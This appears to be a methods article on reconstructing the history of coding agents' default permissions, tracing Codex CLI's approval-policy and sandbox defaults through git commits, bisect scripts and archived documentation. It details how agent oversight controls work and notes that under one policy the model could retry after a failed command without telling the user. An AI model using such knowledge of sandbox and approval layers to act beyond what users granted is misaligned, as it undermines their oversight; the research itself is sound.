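# Reconstructing the history of AI agents' default permissions from open-source code and archived documentation

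## What a default permission is and what dating a change means

A coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to do software work. The user types a request, such as fixing a failing test, and the model responds with an action, such as reading a file, editing a line or running a command. The program carries out the action, returns the result to the model and repeats the cycle until the task ends. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a study of the source code of eleven agents, calls the program around the model the harness. It identifies seven parts in every harness, one of which handles safety and permissions. This part determines which actions run immediately, which need a person's consent and which are forbidden. In the smallest agent studied, it is just a cap on cost and on the number of steps. In Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line agent, it consists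 of written rules, a second model that can review requests, and restrictions that the operating system enforces on three platforms.

A default permission is what an agent may do when the user has not set any permissions. Developers change these defaults over time, and may describe a change in a long announcement or in a single line of a changelog. Researchers can often work out what changed and when from source code, published packages, release notes and old copies of documentation.

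### When the agent asks, and what it can reach

An agent's default permissions depend mainly on two settings, the approval policy and the sandbox. The approval policy determines when the agent must stop and ask a person before acting. The sandbox is the set of limits that the operating system or a container (a sealed-off environment for running programs) enforces on the files and network the agent can reach. OpenAI's *Sandbox* describes them as different controls that work together, and Anthropic makes the same distinction for its agent, Claude Code.

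Neither the approval policy nor the sandbox setting is enough on its own to describe an agent's freedom. Suppose a user asks Codex to correct a spelling mistake in one file and has set the approval policy to `never`, meaning that Codex never stops to ask. If the sandbox is `read-only`, Codex can open the file but cannot change it. If the sandbox is `danger-full-access`, Codex can change that file or any other file the user's account can modify, and use the network, without asking. With the `read-only` sandbox and the `on-request` policy, Codex can make the correction once the user agrees. The `never` policy is therefore part of both the most and the least restrictive of these three combinations, which OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes.

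Agents also combine approval prompts and sandboxing differently by default. In a folder under version control, Codex edits files and runs commands inside the project without asking, but a sandbox blocks its network access and makes it ask before going further. According to Google's *Gemini CLI settings (`/settings` command)*, Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, prompts the user for approval by default and leaves sandboxing of individual tools off. Codex would therefore look more permissive in a history that tracked only approval prompts, while Gemini CLI would look more permissive in one that tracked only those sandbox settings.

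### The effective default

An agent looks for both settings in several places, and for each it uses the value from the highest-ranking place that has one. The usual order, from highest to lowest, is a command-line flag, the project's settings file, the user's settings file, and the value built into the program. The details differ between agents, as OpenAI's *Config basics*, Google's *Gemini CLI configuration* and Anthropic's documentation show.

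| Rank | Codex CLI | Gemini CLI | Claude Code (starting permission mode) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Command-line flags | Command-line arguments | Permission flag on the command line |
| 2 | Named profile (a saved group of settings) | Environment variables | Settings an organisation imposes |
| 3 | Project file, in trusted folders only | System settings file | Settings passed in for one session |
| 4 | User file | Project file | Project files, personal before shared |
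| 5 | System file | User file | User file |
| 6 | Built-in value | System defaults file | Built-in value |
| 7 | | Built-in value | |

In Anthropic's general order for Claude Code settings, the organisation's settings override those passed on the command line. The dedicated flag for the permission mode is outside that order and applies first. For lists of permission rules, Claude Code merges the lists from all files instead of picking one. A researcher therefore has to look up the order for the particular setting, not only for the product.

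A person who has never changed a setting may also be running under a settings file that a colleague committed to the project or an employer installed. The order of the layers has changed over time. An earlier configuration guide from OpenAI has no project layer, and an older copy of Google's *Gemini CLI Configuration* lists five layers where the newer page lists seven.

Even when every layer above it is empty, the built-in value may depend on circumstances. Codex checks whether the folder is under version control and recommends `read-only` if it is not. It may also start in `read-only` until the user marks the folder as trusted. Folder trust is a recorded decision that a project directory is safe. Claude Code's default depends on the plan and the kind of session. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, as it stood in September 2026, a terminal session on a Pro, Max or Team plan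 starts in auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions instead of the user. Enterprise sessions and headless sessions (those without an interactive terminal, as in an automated build pipeline) start in the mode that asks the user before most edits, commands and network use. The first session after an upgrade to a version that introduces the new default usually starts in that mode too.

The effective default is the permission that results after the program applies all its rules for platform, folder trust, interface and saved settings. Claude Code has no single effective default, so a dated statement about its default is incomplete unless it gives the version, plan and interface.

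### Five events that look alike

People say that an agent's permissions "changed" when any of five different things has happened.

A new option changes the default only if it ships switched on. Codex, for instance, gained a setting that can route approval requests to a reviewing model, but its built-in value still sends them to the user, so nothing changes for someone who leaves the setting alone.

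Renaming an option leaves the default unchanged but can mislead anyone tracing its history. On 24 June 2025, a commit (one recorded change to the code) in OpenAI's *codex-rs* (2025), the directory that holds Codex's main code, renamed the approval value `unless-allow-listed` to `untrusted`. Anyone who searches the older code for `untrusted` as an approval value will find nothing and may conclude that the option was new. The same commit also removed another approval value, `AutoEdit`, which the commit's title does not mention. Sometimes only the displayed label changes. Claude Code now displays "Manual" for a mode whose value in the settings file is still `default`, so screenshots from different months can make it look as if a mode was added when none was.

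The built-in value can change, as it did when Anthropic made auto mode the starting point for several Claude Code plans in August 2026. This is what most people mean when they say a default changed, and it affects everyone who gets the built-in value.

Removing an option forces a new default only if that option was the default. OpenAI removed the `untrusted` approval policy in Codex 0.149.0, about fourteen months after giving it that name. In *Codex untrusted Approval Policy Retired*, Crosley (2026) ran the next version with the old value still in the settings file, and the session stopped with an error. Users who had chosen `untrusted` had to change their settings, but users who had never chosen a policy were unaffected because the default was `on-request`. *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (2026) still lists `on-request` as the default after the removal.

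The last event is the hardest to find, because the value keeps its name and place while its meaning changes. The change that removed the `untrusted` policy also affected folders that a user had marked untrusted, which is a separate setting with the same spelling. Codex dropped its list of commands known to be safe, and in those folders it now asks before every command unless a written rule allows it. The user's settings file is unchanged, but the agent can do less without asking. Similarly, before version 2.1.257, Claude Code applied the value `bypassPermissions`, which turns off nearly all checks, from any settings file. Since that version, it has ignored the value in a project's own settings files.

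Neither case affects a user who has set nothing. But if a developer redefined what the default value allows, the default permission would change while the line of code naming that value stayed the same, so a search of that line alone would miss the change.

### The dates one change can have

Suppose the event is clear. It still has several dates.

- **Written:** a developer records the change in a commit.
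- **Merged:** the change enters the project's main line of development.
- **Released:** the developer publishes a version that contains it.
- **Installed:** that version arrives on a particular machine.
- **Documented:** the official manual describes the new behaviour.

OpenAI merged and released the removal of `untrusted` on the same day, 20 August 2026. When Crosley checked the manual on 25 August, OpenAI's page on approvals still included `untrusted` in its table of combinations and used it in a sample settings file. Someone relying on the manual alone would have concluded that the option still existed five days after its removal.

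Users don't all install a change on the same date. Gemini CLI updates itself unless the user turns that off, so most machines probably get a release fairly soon after it comes out, but a machine with updates off can keep an old default indefinitely. The date of an announcement can also differ from all the other dates. Anthropic dated *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) 7 August, but wrote in its opening line that the change was coming "soon".

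Researchers therefore have to state which date they are reporting. "The default changed in August" may be true of the merge but false for most users. The right date depends on the question. The merge date shows when the developers settled on the change, the release and installation dates show which default users had, and the documentation date shows what a careful user could have known. Where the evidence gives no exact day, researchers should report a dating interval, the span between the last evidence of the old default and the first evidence of the new one.

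### Who needs such a history

Most published records of agent permissions describe one moment. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 agents as of 31 December 2025, with 45 fields of information for each, including approval requirements. It is based on public material and correspondence with developers, not on tests of agent behaviour. The Index includes Claude Code, whose default changed within eight months of that date. Barbaste and colleagues come closer to a history because they examined eight of their eleven agents in both April and July 2026, but two observations can only show that a change happened at some point between them.

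People who study how agents are used need more precise dates. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* (2026) reports Anthropic's finding that new Claude Code users rely on full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and that the share rises with experience. That figure depends on the default at the time. Anthropic's study, reposted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), notes that Claude Code then required users to approve each action manually, so part of the rise may come from users adjusting the product to their preferences. The same measurement taken after August 2026 would start from a different default, so researchers would need the date of the change to compare the two.

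Replication raises a similar problem. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) prints the settings file it used for Claude Code, which approves file edits in advance, blocks web access and turns the sandbox on, so another team can rebuild those conditions. If a paper says only that an experiment ran on default settings in a given month, readers have to find out what the defaults were. Investigators have to do the same to learn what an agent could have done on the day it deleted something.

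### The records, and the agents used as examples

Most programmers use Git to keep the history of source code. Each commit stores an author, dates, a message and the state of the files, so anyone with a copy of the history can recover an earlier version and see which lines changed. Sites such as GitHub also store pull requests, which are proposals to merge a change, and the discussion about them.

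A package registry is a public store from which users install programs. The npm registry hosts programs written in JavaScript and other languages, and PyPI hosts Python programs. Registries record each version's number and release date and usually keep old versions available, so a researcher can run an old version and observe what it does. Crosley tested Codex 0.149.1 this way, using npm.

Web archives, such as the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, keep copies of web pages, called snapshots, with the time of capture. A snapshot is good evidence that a page contained certain words at that time, but it cannot show when they first appeared there.

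Five agents serve as examples. Four have open code: Codex CLI, Gemini CLI, Cline (which works inside a code editor), and OpenHands (a platform for running agents that also comes as a developer toolkit). The fifth, Claude Code, has no officially published source, so Barbaste and colleagues had to study an unofficially circulated copy. Programs sold under the same name may not all be open. The code for Codex's command-line program was public, but the code for its editor extension was not, and the published list of changes concentrated on the command-line program. In *Approval mode disappeared from Codex IDE extension?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user of the extension could not tell whether a missing permission control was a bug or a deliberate change.

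## Finding the code that sets a default, worked through on Codex CLI

OpenAI publishes the code of Codex CLI with its git history, so a researcher can find the line that sets a default and trace it to the commit that added it. This helps because developers often don't label commits that change a default. Codex used to default to the approval policy `untrusted`, under which it asked before running any command outside a built-in list of harmless ones such as `ls`. It now defaults to `on-request`, which lets the model decide when to ask. OpenAI made the switch on 7 August 2025 in a commit called *Onboarding flow with persistence* (#1929), whose title and description don't mention approvals. The commit adds 435 lines and deletes 190, but the switch replaces only one line.

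### From the name of a setting to the line behind it

The searches need a full copy of the repository. A shallow copy (`git clone --depth 1`) has the latest files and almost none of the history. Start with the name a user would type in a settings file, here `approval_policy`, and find where the program reads it:

```
git grep -n 'approval_policy' HEAD -- codex-rs
git grep -n 'enum AskForApproval' 89ecc00b79
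```

`git grep` searches the files as they were at a given commit, and `HEAD` means the latest one. The first search leads to code that stores the setting in the type `AskForApproval`, and the second finds that type's definition. Codex is now written in Rust, where an `enum` lists the values a setting can take, and `#[default]` above one of them makes it the built-in value. At commit `89ecc00b79`, from 14 November 2025, `#[default]` is above `OnRequest`. That commit is an easier starting point than the latest code because OpenAI reorganised its permission code in April 2026.

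Git calculates a commit's identifier from its contents and ancestors, so a researcher who finds a commit on a mirror (someone else's copy of the repository) can look up the same identifier in OpenAI's copy with `git show`.

The next step is to trace the lines backwards. Put the path that `git grep` printed in place of `FILE`:

```
git blame -w -C -C -L '/enum AskForApproval/,/^}/' 89ecc00b79 -- FILE
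git log -L '/enum AskForApproval/,/^}/:FILE' 89ecc00b79
```

`git blame` prints the last commit to change each line. Its `-w` option ignores changes in spacing, and `-C -C` looks for lines that developers moved or copied from other files. `git log -L` prints every commit that changed the chosen lines, with its diff. For the marker above `OnRequest`, these commands lead to #1929, which also deletes the marker above `UnlessTrusted`, the code's name for `untrusted`.

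A default may be older than the commit that added the line now setting it. The sandbox setting has its own `#[default]` marker, above `ReadOnly`, which OpenAI added on 7 July 2025 in *add support for --sandbox flag* (#1476). But read-only was already the default, because the code that loads the settings called a function for the read-only policy whenever the user gave none. #1476 replaced that call with the marker. The README text that the commit deletes also gives read-only as the default. It therefore helps to read the lines a commit deletes as well, and then continue the search from its parent commit, which git writes as the commit's identifier followed by `^`.

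### Searching for text that came and went

Tracing works only for lines that still exist. To find text that developers have since removed, search the changes themselves:

```
git log --oneline -S'unless-allow-listed' -- codex-rs
git log --oneline -G'#\[default\]' -- FILE
```

With `-S`, git counts how often a string occurs in each file before and after a commit, and lists the commit only if a count changed. With `-G`, it lists every commit that added or removed a line matching the pattern. The commit in #1929, the most important change in the history of Codex's approval default, removes one `#[default]` from the file and adds another a few lines further down. Because the count stays the same, a search with `-S'#[default]'` misses this commit, while `-G` finds it.

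Renamed values need one search per name. The `-S` search above finds the commit of 24 June 2025, *rename unless-allow-listed to untrusted* (#1378). Michael Bolin of OpenAI explains in the commit message that "trusted" describes the commands more accurately than "safe". That commit changed the word users type, and #1385 changed the name inside the code from `UnlessAllowListed` to `UnlessTrusted` a day later. A researcher who searches only for the internal name will date the renaming one day late. The error is harmless here, but it could matter if a release had come out between the two commits.

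Since November 2025, `untrusted` has been a value of the folder-trust setting, `trust_level`, as well as of `approval_policy`. To tell the two uses apart in old settings files, Crosley searched for the whole phrase `approval_policy = "untrusted"`. Doing the same in a history search keeps the results readable.

Sometimes a project replaces a whole set of related names at once. In late April 2026 OpenAI replaced `SandboxPolicy` with a structure called `PermissionProfile` as the main form in which Codex stores permissions. *make runtime config profile-backed* (#19606), dated 26 April, adds ready-made profiles that, according to its message, match the old defaults. A commit the next day, *derive config defaults as profiles*, moved the defaults to profiles. OpenAI's *Permissions* lists the built-in profiles as `:read-only`, `:workspace` and `:danger-full-access`, so `workspace-write` has become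 `:workspace`. Anyone who searches recent code for the old names may find only the parts that keep older settings working.

### Moved files and tests

Developers also move code between files, and a plain search of one path stops at the move. `git log --follow --name-status -- FILE` follows a file through a rename, but only one file at a time. The definition of `AskForApproval` was in Codex's core package on 7 August 2025 and, according to the message of #2423, in a separate package called `codex-protocol` by 18 August. Someone who ran `git blame` on the new file without `-C` could mistake the move for the origin of the default.

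No Git option traces code through a rewrite in another language, because Git doesn't record that a line of Rust does the job of an older line of TypeScript. Codex CLI began as a TypeScript program in the directory `codex-cli`, and its developers built the Rust version alongside it in `codex-rs`. A researcher therefore has to find the default in each program separately and join the two histories by hand.

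Tests are often the quickest way to find a default, because developers write the expected result into them. The November commit, *Handle "Don't Trust" directory selection in onboarding* (#4941), contains a test named `test_untrusted_project_gets_workspace_write_sandbox`. The name gives the rule, and the body adds an exception for Windows. A search such as `git grep -n 'fn test_.*\(sandbox\|approval\)'` lists candidate tests.

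Tests help find a default only if someone wrote one that checks it. The commit in #1929 changed the fallback for the whole program, but none of its 13 files contains a changed test. Apparently no test at the time checked which value Codex used when the user hadn't set one.

### Running old versions with git bisect

A text search can miss a change in what a value such as `workspace-write` allows, so researchers also need to run old versions. With `git bisect`, they need only about ten runs to search a thousand commits. The researcher names one commit with the old behaviour and one with the new. Git then checks out a commit halfway between them, runs a script that tests which behaviour it has, and repeats the process on the half that contains the change.

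For example, the script below checks whether a sandboxed command can write to `/tmp`, the folder where programs on Linux and macOS keep temporary files. It builds Codex and points it at an empty settings folder through the variable `CODEX_HOME`. The script needs no account because it uses a debugging command that runs a program inside the sandbox without calling a model.

```
#!/bin/sh
# exit 0: /tmp is closed   exit 1: /tmp is open   exit 125: cannot tell
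unset TMPDIR
(cd codex-rs && cargo build -q -p codex-cli) || exit 125
codex="$PWD/codex-rs/target/debug/codex"
export CODEX_HOME="$(mktemp -d)"
work="$(mktemp -d "$HOME/probe.XXXXXX")"
cd "$work" || exit 125
"$codex" debug landlock --full-auto touch inside
[ -e inside ] || exit 125
"$codex" debug landlock --full-auto touch "/tmp/probe.$$"
if rm "/tmp/probe.$$" 2>/dev/null; then exit 1; fi
exit 0
```

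Save it outside the repository as `probe.sh`, make it executable, and start the search:

```
git bisect start --term-old=closed --term-new=open
git bisect open bc28b87c7b      # 7 August 2025, #1929
git bisect closed e0c08cea4f    # 7 July 2025, #1476
git bisect run ../probe.sh
```

The search should end at *add /tmp by default* (#1919), merged early on 7 August 2025. A text search for `/tmp` would find the same commit, but only if the researcher already suspected that `/tmp` was involved. A broader script that tried to write in twenty places wouldn't require that suspicion.

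The test file called `inside` is a control. OpenAI's README of July 2025 warns that the Linux sandbox may not work inside a container such as Docker. Without the control, if no sandboxed command could run, the script would report `/tmp` as closed every time and git would identify the wrong commit. The script therefore returns 125 when the control fails, which makes git skip that commit. It also returns 125 when a build fails, which is common with old code. Several commit messages from August 2025 record tests that failed because the installed Rust compiler was too old.

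The empty settings folder also keeps a researcher from mistaking personal settings for defaults. The message of *improve output of /status* (#1936) shows sample output from Codex's status screen, with approvals set to `on-request` and the sandbox to `workspace-write`. OpenAI merged it about five hours before #1929, when Codex still defaulted to `untrusted` and `read-only`. The developer had presumably chosen the sample's settings on their own machine, and a researcher who took them for the defaults would date the change too early.

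The approval policy is harder to test by script because `/status` is part of an interactive screen. One way to check it is to add a small test that loads the settings from an empty folder and prints the result, as the tests in #4941 do. A single command may be enough to check whether an option has been removed. Crosley found that on version 0.149.1, `codex -a untrusted --version` fails with an error listing the values still allowed.

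A bisect result applies only to the machine and folder on which the bisect ran. A bisect on Linux can't detect a change that applies only to Windows. Bisecting also assumes that the behaviour changed once. If a default changed, changed back and changed again, git will report one of those changes without indicating that there were others.

### The timeline

These searches and the commit messages give the following history. The dates are those git shows for each commit on the main branch, which can differ from the day a developer wrote the code. Pull request numbers don't show the order in which changes were merged, because GitHub assigns them when someone opens the pull request. For example, OpenAI merged #4941 more than two weeks after #5568.

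The table includes `on-request`, an option that the searches so far have not covered, which was added in *Add OnRequest approval_policy* (#1865). It also includes OpenAI's deprecation of `on-failure` in *Deprecate approval_policy: on-failure* (#11631). Under that older policy, Codex asked for approval only after a command had failed in the sandbox.

| Date | Commit in OpenAI's Codex repository | Effect for a user who had set nothing |
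|---|---|---|
| 24 June 2025 | rename unless-allow-listed to untrusted (#1378) | None: same default, new name |
| 7 July 2025 | add support for --sandbox flag (#1476) | None: still `read-only` |
| 5 August 2025 | Add OnRequest approval_policy (#1865) | None: new option |
| 7 August 2025, 00:17 | add /tmp by default (#1919) | None yet: widens `workspace-write` |
| 7 August 2025, 01:55 | change shell_environment_policy (#1904) | Commands start from all the user's environment variables |
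| 7 August 2025, 09:27 | Onboarding flow with persistence (#1929) | Fallback becomes `on-request`; trusted folders become writable |
| 28 October 2025 (UTC) | clarify Windows auto mode requirements (#5568) | On Windows, `workspace-write` becomes `read-only` |
| 14 November 2025 | Handle "Don't Trust" directory selection (#4941) | New defaults for folders the user declines to trust |
| 12 February 2026 | Deprecate approval_policy: on-failure (#11631) | None |
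| 27 April 2026 | derive config defaults as profiles | None intended: new internal form |
| 20 August 2026 | Retire the untrusted approval policy (#39630) | None, except in folders marked untrusted |

The repository's history starts earlier than the table, with an initial commit on 16 April 2025. The TypeScript program of that spring had three modes. The default, `suggest`, asked before every file edit and every shell command. `auto-edit` approved edits automatically but asked about commands, and `full-auto` approved both. *Hedwig and the Case for Dynamic Autonomy* (July 2026) still describes these as Codex's current modes, although that description was about a year out of date by then.

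By early July 2025 the README described the Rust program's default as `untrusted` with `read-only`. This was close to `suggest` in effect, since Codex still asked about anything beyond simple reading. Unlike under `suggest`, Codex ran approved commands outside the sandbox, on the reasoning that approval implied trust. The commit that introduced `--sandbox` kept these defaults but dropped support for the older `[sandbox]` section of the settings file, so people who had used that section to choose a sandbox had to choose again under the new name.

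### 7 August 2025

Three changes to Codex's defaults entered the code within about nine hours that day, and none of their titles contains the word "permission" or "approval".

The first was `/tmp`, which #1919 added for everyone. Until then, `workspace-write` had let commands write to the project folder and, on macOS, to the user's own temporary folder. According to the commit message, setting `exclude_slash_tmp = false` turns the change off, but this must be a slip for `true`, because the option excludes the folder. Commit messages are good evidence of what a developer intended, but the program's actual behavior depends on the code.

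At 01:55 OpenAI changed which environment variables Codex passes to the commands it runs. These are named values, such as the user's home folder or an access key, that one program passes to another. #1904 made Codex start from all of them instead of a core set because, Bolin wrote, the old default had been "too clever". The change affects what a command can read, but a history that tracks only the approval policy and the sandbox would omit it.

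The next change was #1929, which earlier commits had hinted at. The message of *First pass at a TUI onboarding* (#1876), from the day before, lists having the new start screens set the default approval and sandbox modes as a next step. Another commit from 6 August, *Migrate GitWarning to OnboardingScreen* (#1915), "paves the way" for approval settings by directory. When a commit's message is as short as that of #1929, the neighbouring commits are often the best explanation of its purpose.

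Besides moving the fallback, #1929 added the trust question. At startup Codex checks whether the user has set an approval policy or a sandbox on the command line, an approval policy in a named profile, or either one in the main settings file. If so, it skips the question. If not, it looks for a saved decision about the folder. If the folder is trusted, Codex uses `on-request` and `workspace-write`. Otherwise it asks. If the user answers "yes", Codex saves the answer in the user's settings file and doesn't ask about that folder again.

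The question also has a default answer. Codex highlights the answer that lets it work without asking for approval if the folder is under version control, and the cautious answer otherwise. A user who just presses Enter in an ordinary software project therefore grants the wider permissions. Searching for a configuration value won't reveal this, because the highlighted answer is set in the code that draws the screen.

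On 6 August the code would have given that user `untrusted` and `read-only`. By mid-morning on 7 August, after one press of Enter, it gave them `on-request`, a writable project folder, a writable `/tmp` and commands that started from the full set of environment variables. When these changes reached people's machines depends on the releases. Headless runs kept the same approval policy throughout, because `codex exec`, the headless command, always used `never`, according to that week's configuration guide.

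How much freedom `on-request` gives depends partly on text written for the model. Under the rules in #1865, Codex runs a command in the sandbox without asking, unless the model requests permission to leave the sandbox. If the command fails, the error goes back to the model, whereas under `on-failure` Codex would have asked the user. The guidance on when to request permission is in the shell tool's description, which lists examples such as `npm install`. If OpenAI rewrote that description, Codex might ask more or less often even if no setting changed. In the first version, the description for a read-only sandbox instructs the model to request permission through a parameter, even though the code supplies that parameter only for `workspace-write`.

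### A default that the program computes

The marker `#[default]` is the whole answer only when nothing else intervenes. By November 2025 quite a lot did.

OpenAI made the first change on Windows, merging *clarify Windows auto mode requirements* (#5568) in late October. The commit turns `workspace-write` into `read-only` on Windows, even for users who had asked for `workspace-write`, though its title suggests only a change of wording. It also skips the trust question there so that new folders stay read-only. The accompanying messages directed users who wanted more permissions to full access or to WSL, which runs Linux inside Windows. On 18 November, #6618 replaced the advice to install WSL with an offer to turn on a Windows sandbox.

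Between those two commits OpenAI repaired the trust question. Since August, a user could answer "No, ask me to approve edits and commands", but the code for that answer saved nothing and left the permissions as they were. The result was `on-request` with `read-only`, and users reported that Codex blocked their edits when it should have asked about them. The code had the gap for about fourteen weeks. #4941 closed it by saving the refusal as `trust_level = "untrusted"` and giving such folders their own defaults. In outline, the rules became:

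```
approval policy
    the user's own setting, if there is one
    otherwise, folder marked trusted:     on-request
    otherwise, folder marked untrusted:   untrusted
    otherwise:                            the value under #[default]

sandbox
    the user's own setting, if there is one
    otherwise, folder marked either way:  workspace-write
    otherwise:                            read-only
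    finally, on Windows:                  workspace-write becomes read-only
```

For someone who had set nothing, this gives several effective defaults in a single version:

| Saved decision about the folder | Approval policy | Sandbox on macOS and Linux | Sandbox on Windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | `on-request` | `read-only` | `read-only` |
| Trusted | `on-request` | `workspace-write` | `read-only` |
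| Untrusted | `untrusted` | `workspace-write` | `read-only` |

Only the top row comes from the `#[default]` markers. A researcher who stopped there would report `on-request` with `read-only`, which is correct for a folder the user has made no decision about but wrong on macOS and Linux once the user has made one.

The table also shows that "more restrictive" can be ambiguous. For someone on a Mac who declined to trust a folder, #4941 tightened the approval policy, because Codex now prompted before every command outside its safe list. But it also loosened the sandbox, the operating system's limits on what a command can do, by making the folder writable instead of read-only.

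To find rules like these, look for every place where the code chooses a value:

```
git grep -n 'AskForApproval::' 89ecc00b79 -- codex-rs
git grep -n 'target_os = "windows"' 89ecc00b79 -- codex-rs
git grep -n 'fn derive_sandbox_policy' 89ecc00b79
```

The first search returns each line that names an approval value, including the branches for trusted and untrusted folders. The second finds code that behaves differently on Windows. The third finds the function that determines the sandbox. When OpenAI added this function in #1476, it used the user's setting, or read-only if there was none. By November, its result also depended on whether the folder was trusted. Running `git log -L` on the function's lines shows each addition in turn, which is more useful for a computed default than the history of any single value.

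The sandbox's limits can also change outside these rules. On 15 December 2025, OpenAI merged pull request #8088, which affects a project's `.codex` folder, where Codex's settings for the project can be stored. The change makes this folder read-only even when the folder around it is writable. As a result, the `workspace-write` sandbox mode allowed slightly less under the same name.

### What happened to `--full-auto`

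The flag `--full-auto` was never a default, but many people used it in scripts, and its behavior changed while its name stayed the same. In the TypeScript program, `full-auto` approved edits and commands automatically. In the Rust program of July 2025, according to the README in #1476, the flag stood for `on-failure` with `workspace-write`, which meant Codex ran each command in the sandbox and, if it failed, asked whether to retry it outside.

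Later the flag came to mean `on-request` with `workspace-write`. The help text didn't keep up. On 11 November 2025 a contributor, lionelchg (2025), corrected it from `on-failure` to `on-request` and quoted the code to show that the program already behaved that way. That fix gives the latest possible date for the change of meaning. The earliest is 5 August, when `on-request` first existed. The dating interval is therefore 5 August to 11 November 2025, and one search of the file that lionelchg quoted should narrow it to a single commit:

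```
git log -p -G'AskForApproval::On(Failure|Request)' eb1c651 -- codex-rs/tui/src/lib.rs
```

Under `on-failure`, Codex prompted the user when a command failed. Under `on-request`, the model decided whether to prompt, so it could read the error and try something else without telling the user. An unedited script that contained `--full-auto` throughout 2025 would have run under both settings.

OpenAI then removed the flag in stages. *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* traces the deprecation to #20133, in version 0.128.0, and the final removal from `codex exec` to #36054, in an early build of 0.152.0. When it was deprecated, the flag already had no effect in the interactive program, because the permissions it selected had become the default. The article is less reliable on the flag's origins. It describes `--full-auto` as undocumented and missing from the help text, but the README explained it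 in July 2025 and lionelchg's fix corrected its help text. Its description of the flag as running without approval prompts fits `codex exec`, which didn't prompt with or without the flag.

### From February 2026 to the present

OpenAI deprecated `on-failure` on 12 February 2026. Dylan Hurd wrote in #11631 that it generally performed worse than `on-request` and that the team wanted to support fewer combinations. OpenAI's *Command line options* now recommends `on-request` for interactive use and `never` for unattended runs.

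When OpenAI retired the `untrusted` policy on 20 August 2026, it undid part of the November rules, which had applied that policy to folders marked untrusted. For those folders, OpenAI replaced it with a stricter policy, under which Codex asks before running any command that no written rule allows.

Several later changes affect what Codex may do by default. According to *Codex CLI Permission Hardening*, the sandbox on Linux and Windows used to let a command through when it could not work out a path's permissions, but has blocked such commands since version 0.150.0. According to the release notes collected in Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026), version 0.169.0, from 13 November 2026, changed how `codex exec` runs in untrusted folders. It now leaves a project's own settings and its MCP servers (outside programs that give the agent extra tools) switched off there, even when the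 user requests a writable sandbox on the command line. A new flag, `--trust`, records trust explicitly. OpenAI listed the change as a bug fix.

The notes for versions 0.166.0 to 0.170.0, which run from 29 October to 18 November 2026, announce no new fallback for the approval policy. That is weak evidence, given how quietly OpenAI changed the fallback in August 2025. A search of the code between two releases is a better check, and it also covers September and October:

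```
git log --oneline -G'OnRequest|PermissionProfile::(read_only|workspace_write)' \
    rust-v0.149.0..rust-v0.170.0 -- codex-rs
```

The pattern uses the names that were current in spring 2026, and OpenAI is still replacing the older ones. Version 0.170.0 removed another piece of the old sandbox code (#61144). If the search returns nothing, the first check is to run `git grep` on the newer release to see whether it still contains the names.

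## What the dates in a git history mean

Git stores two dates in every commit, and neither has to be the day the change reached the project's main branch. The author date is when someone first made the commit. The committer date is when someone last rewrote it, for example to correct the message or to move the change onto newer code. In most commits the two are identical, but a researcher can't assume so, and `git log` and `git show` print only the author date by default. This command prints both in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), followed by the committer's name:

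```
TZ=UTC git log --date=iso-strict-local --format='%h | %ad | %cd | %cn | %s'
```

### Whose clock supplies the date

Git normally takes both dates from the clock of the computer it runs on, without checking that the clock is right. A developer can also set either date by hand, using the variables `GIT_AUTHOR_DATE` and `GIT_COMMITTER_DATE` described in Git's *Date Formats*. Git's own date format is the number of seconds since the start of 1970, plus a time-zone offset such as `+0100`.

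When someone merges a pull request with the button on GitHub's website, GitHub's server creates the new commit and sets its time. GitHub signs its merge and squash commits with its own key, and the website labels them "Verified". Developers can sign commits too, so the label is evidence that the server set the time only when the signature is GitHub's.

A commit's identifier also depends on both dates, as *Estimating Patch Propagation Times across (Blockchain) Forks* (Andreina, Marson and colleagues, 2022) explains in detail. Changing either date therefore changes the identifier of that commit and of every later commit built on it. If a mirror has the same identifier as OpenAI's copy, the dates match too, but this doesn't show that they were right, because the mirror only copied them.

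### One change, three dates

The script below builds a tiny repository in which a developer relaxes a default on Monday 3 March 2025, revises the commit on Wednesday and merges it on Friday. The function `at` runs a git command with the clock set to a given day.

```
at() { d="$1T10:00:00+0000"; shift; GIT_AUTHOR_DATE=$d GIT_COMMITTER_DATE=$d git "$@"; }
git init -q -b main demo && cd demo
echo 'ask = always' > defaults && git add defaults
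at 2025-03-01 commit -q -m 'First version'
git switch -q -c relax
echo 'ask = on-request' > defaults
at 2025-03-03 commit -q -a -m 'Ask less often'
at 2025-03-05 commit -q --amend --no-edit
git switch -q main
at 2025-03-07 merge -q --no-ff -m 'Merge relax' relax
git log -2 --date=short --format='%ad  %cd  %s'
```

The last command prints the author date, the committer date and the title:

```
2025-03-07  2025-03-07  Merge relax
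2025-03-03  2025-03-05  Ask less often
```

`git blame` attributes the new line to the commit "Ask less often", dated 3 March, but the main branch had the old default until 7 March. The merge date is in a different commit, which `git log --first-parent -m -G'on-request' main` finds by following only the main branch and treating each merge as a single change.

What happens to the dates depends on how a project merges:

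| How the change reaches the branch | Author date | Committer date |
|---|---|---|
| Merge commit | Unchanged; the merge commit has the merge time | Unchanged; the merge commit has the merge time |
| Fast-forward | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| "Squash and merge" on GitHub | Merge time | Merge time |
| "Rebase and merge" on GitHub | Unchanged | Merge time |
| Cherry-pick | Unchanged | Time of copying |

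In a fast-forward, git moves the branch ahead to commits that already follow from it without making a merge commit, so the history has no merge date. Squashing combines all the commits of a pull request into one new commit, and GitHub's *Pull request merges* warns that the intermediate commits aren't kept separately on the main branch. Rebasing copies each commit on top of newer code. Rebasing on GitHub always updates the committer details, whereas `git rebase` on a developer's machine sometimes leaves them unchanged.

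A cherry-pick copies a single commit to another branch, often to bring a fix into an older release. If a developer cherry-picks a commit that changes a default, the change appears twice in the repository, with the same author date but different committer dates.

The gap between writing a change and merging it can be long. *The Sound of Silence* (2020), a study of the Linux kernel, reports that patches typically take weeks to months to reach the repository. Andreina and colleagues describe a faster case in Bitcoin, where developers fixed a serious flaw on 23 September 2017 and merged the fix on 27 September. Dash, a cryptocurrency built on Bitcoin's code, did not adopt the fix until 19 November 2019.

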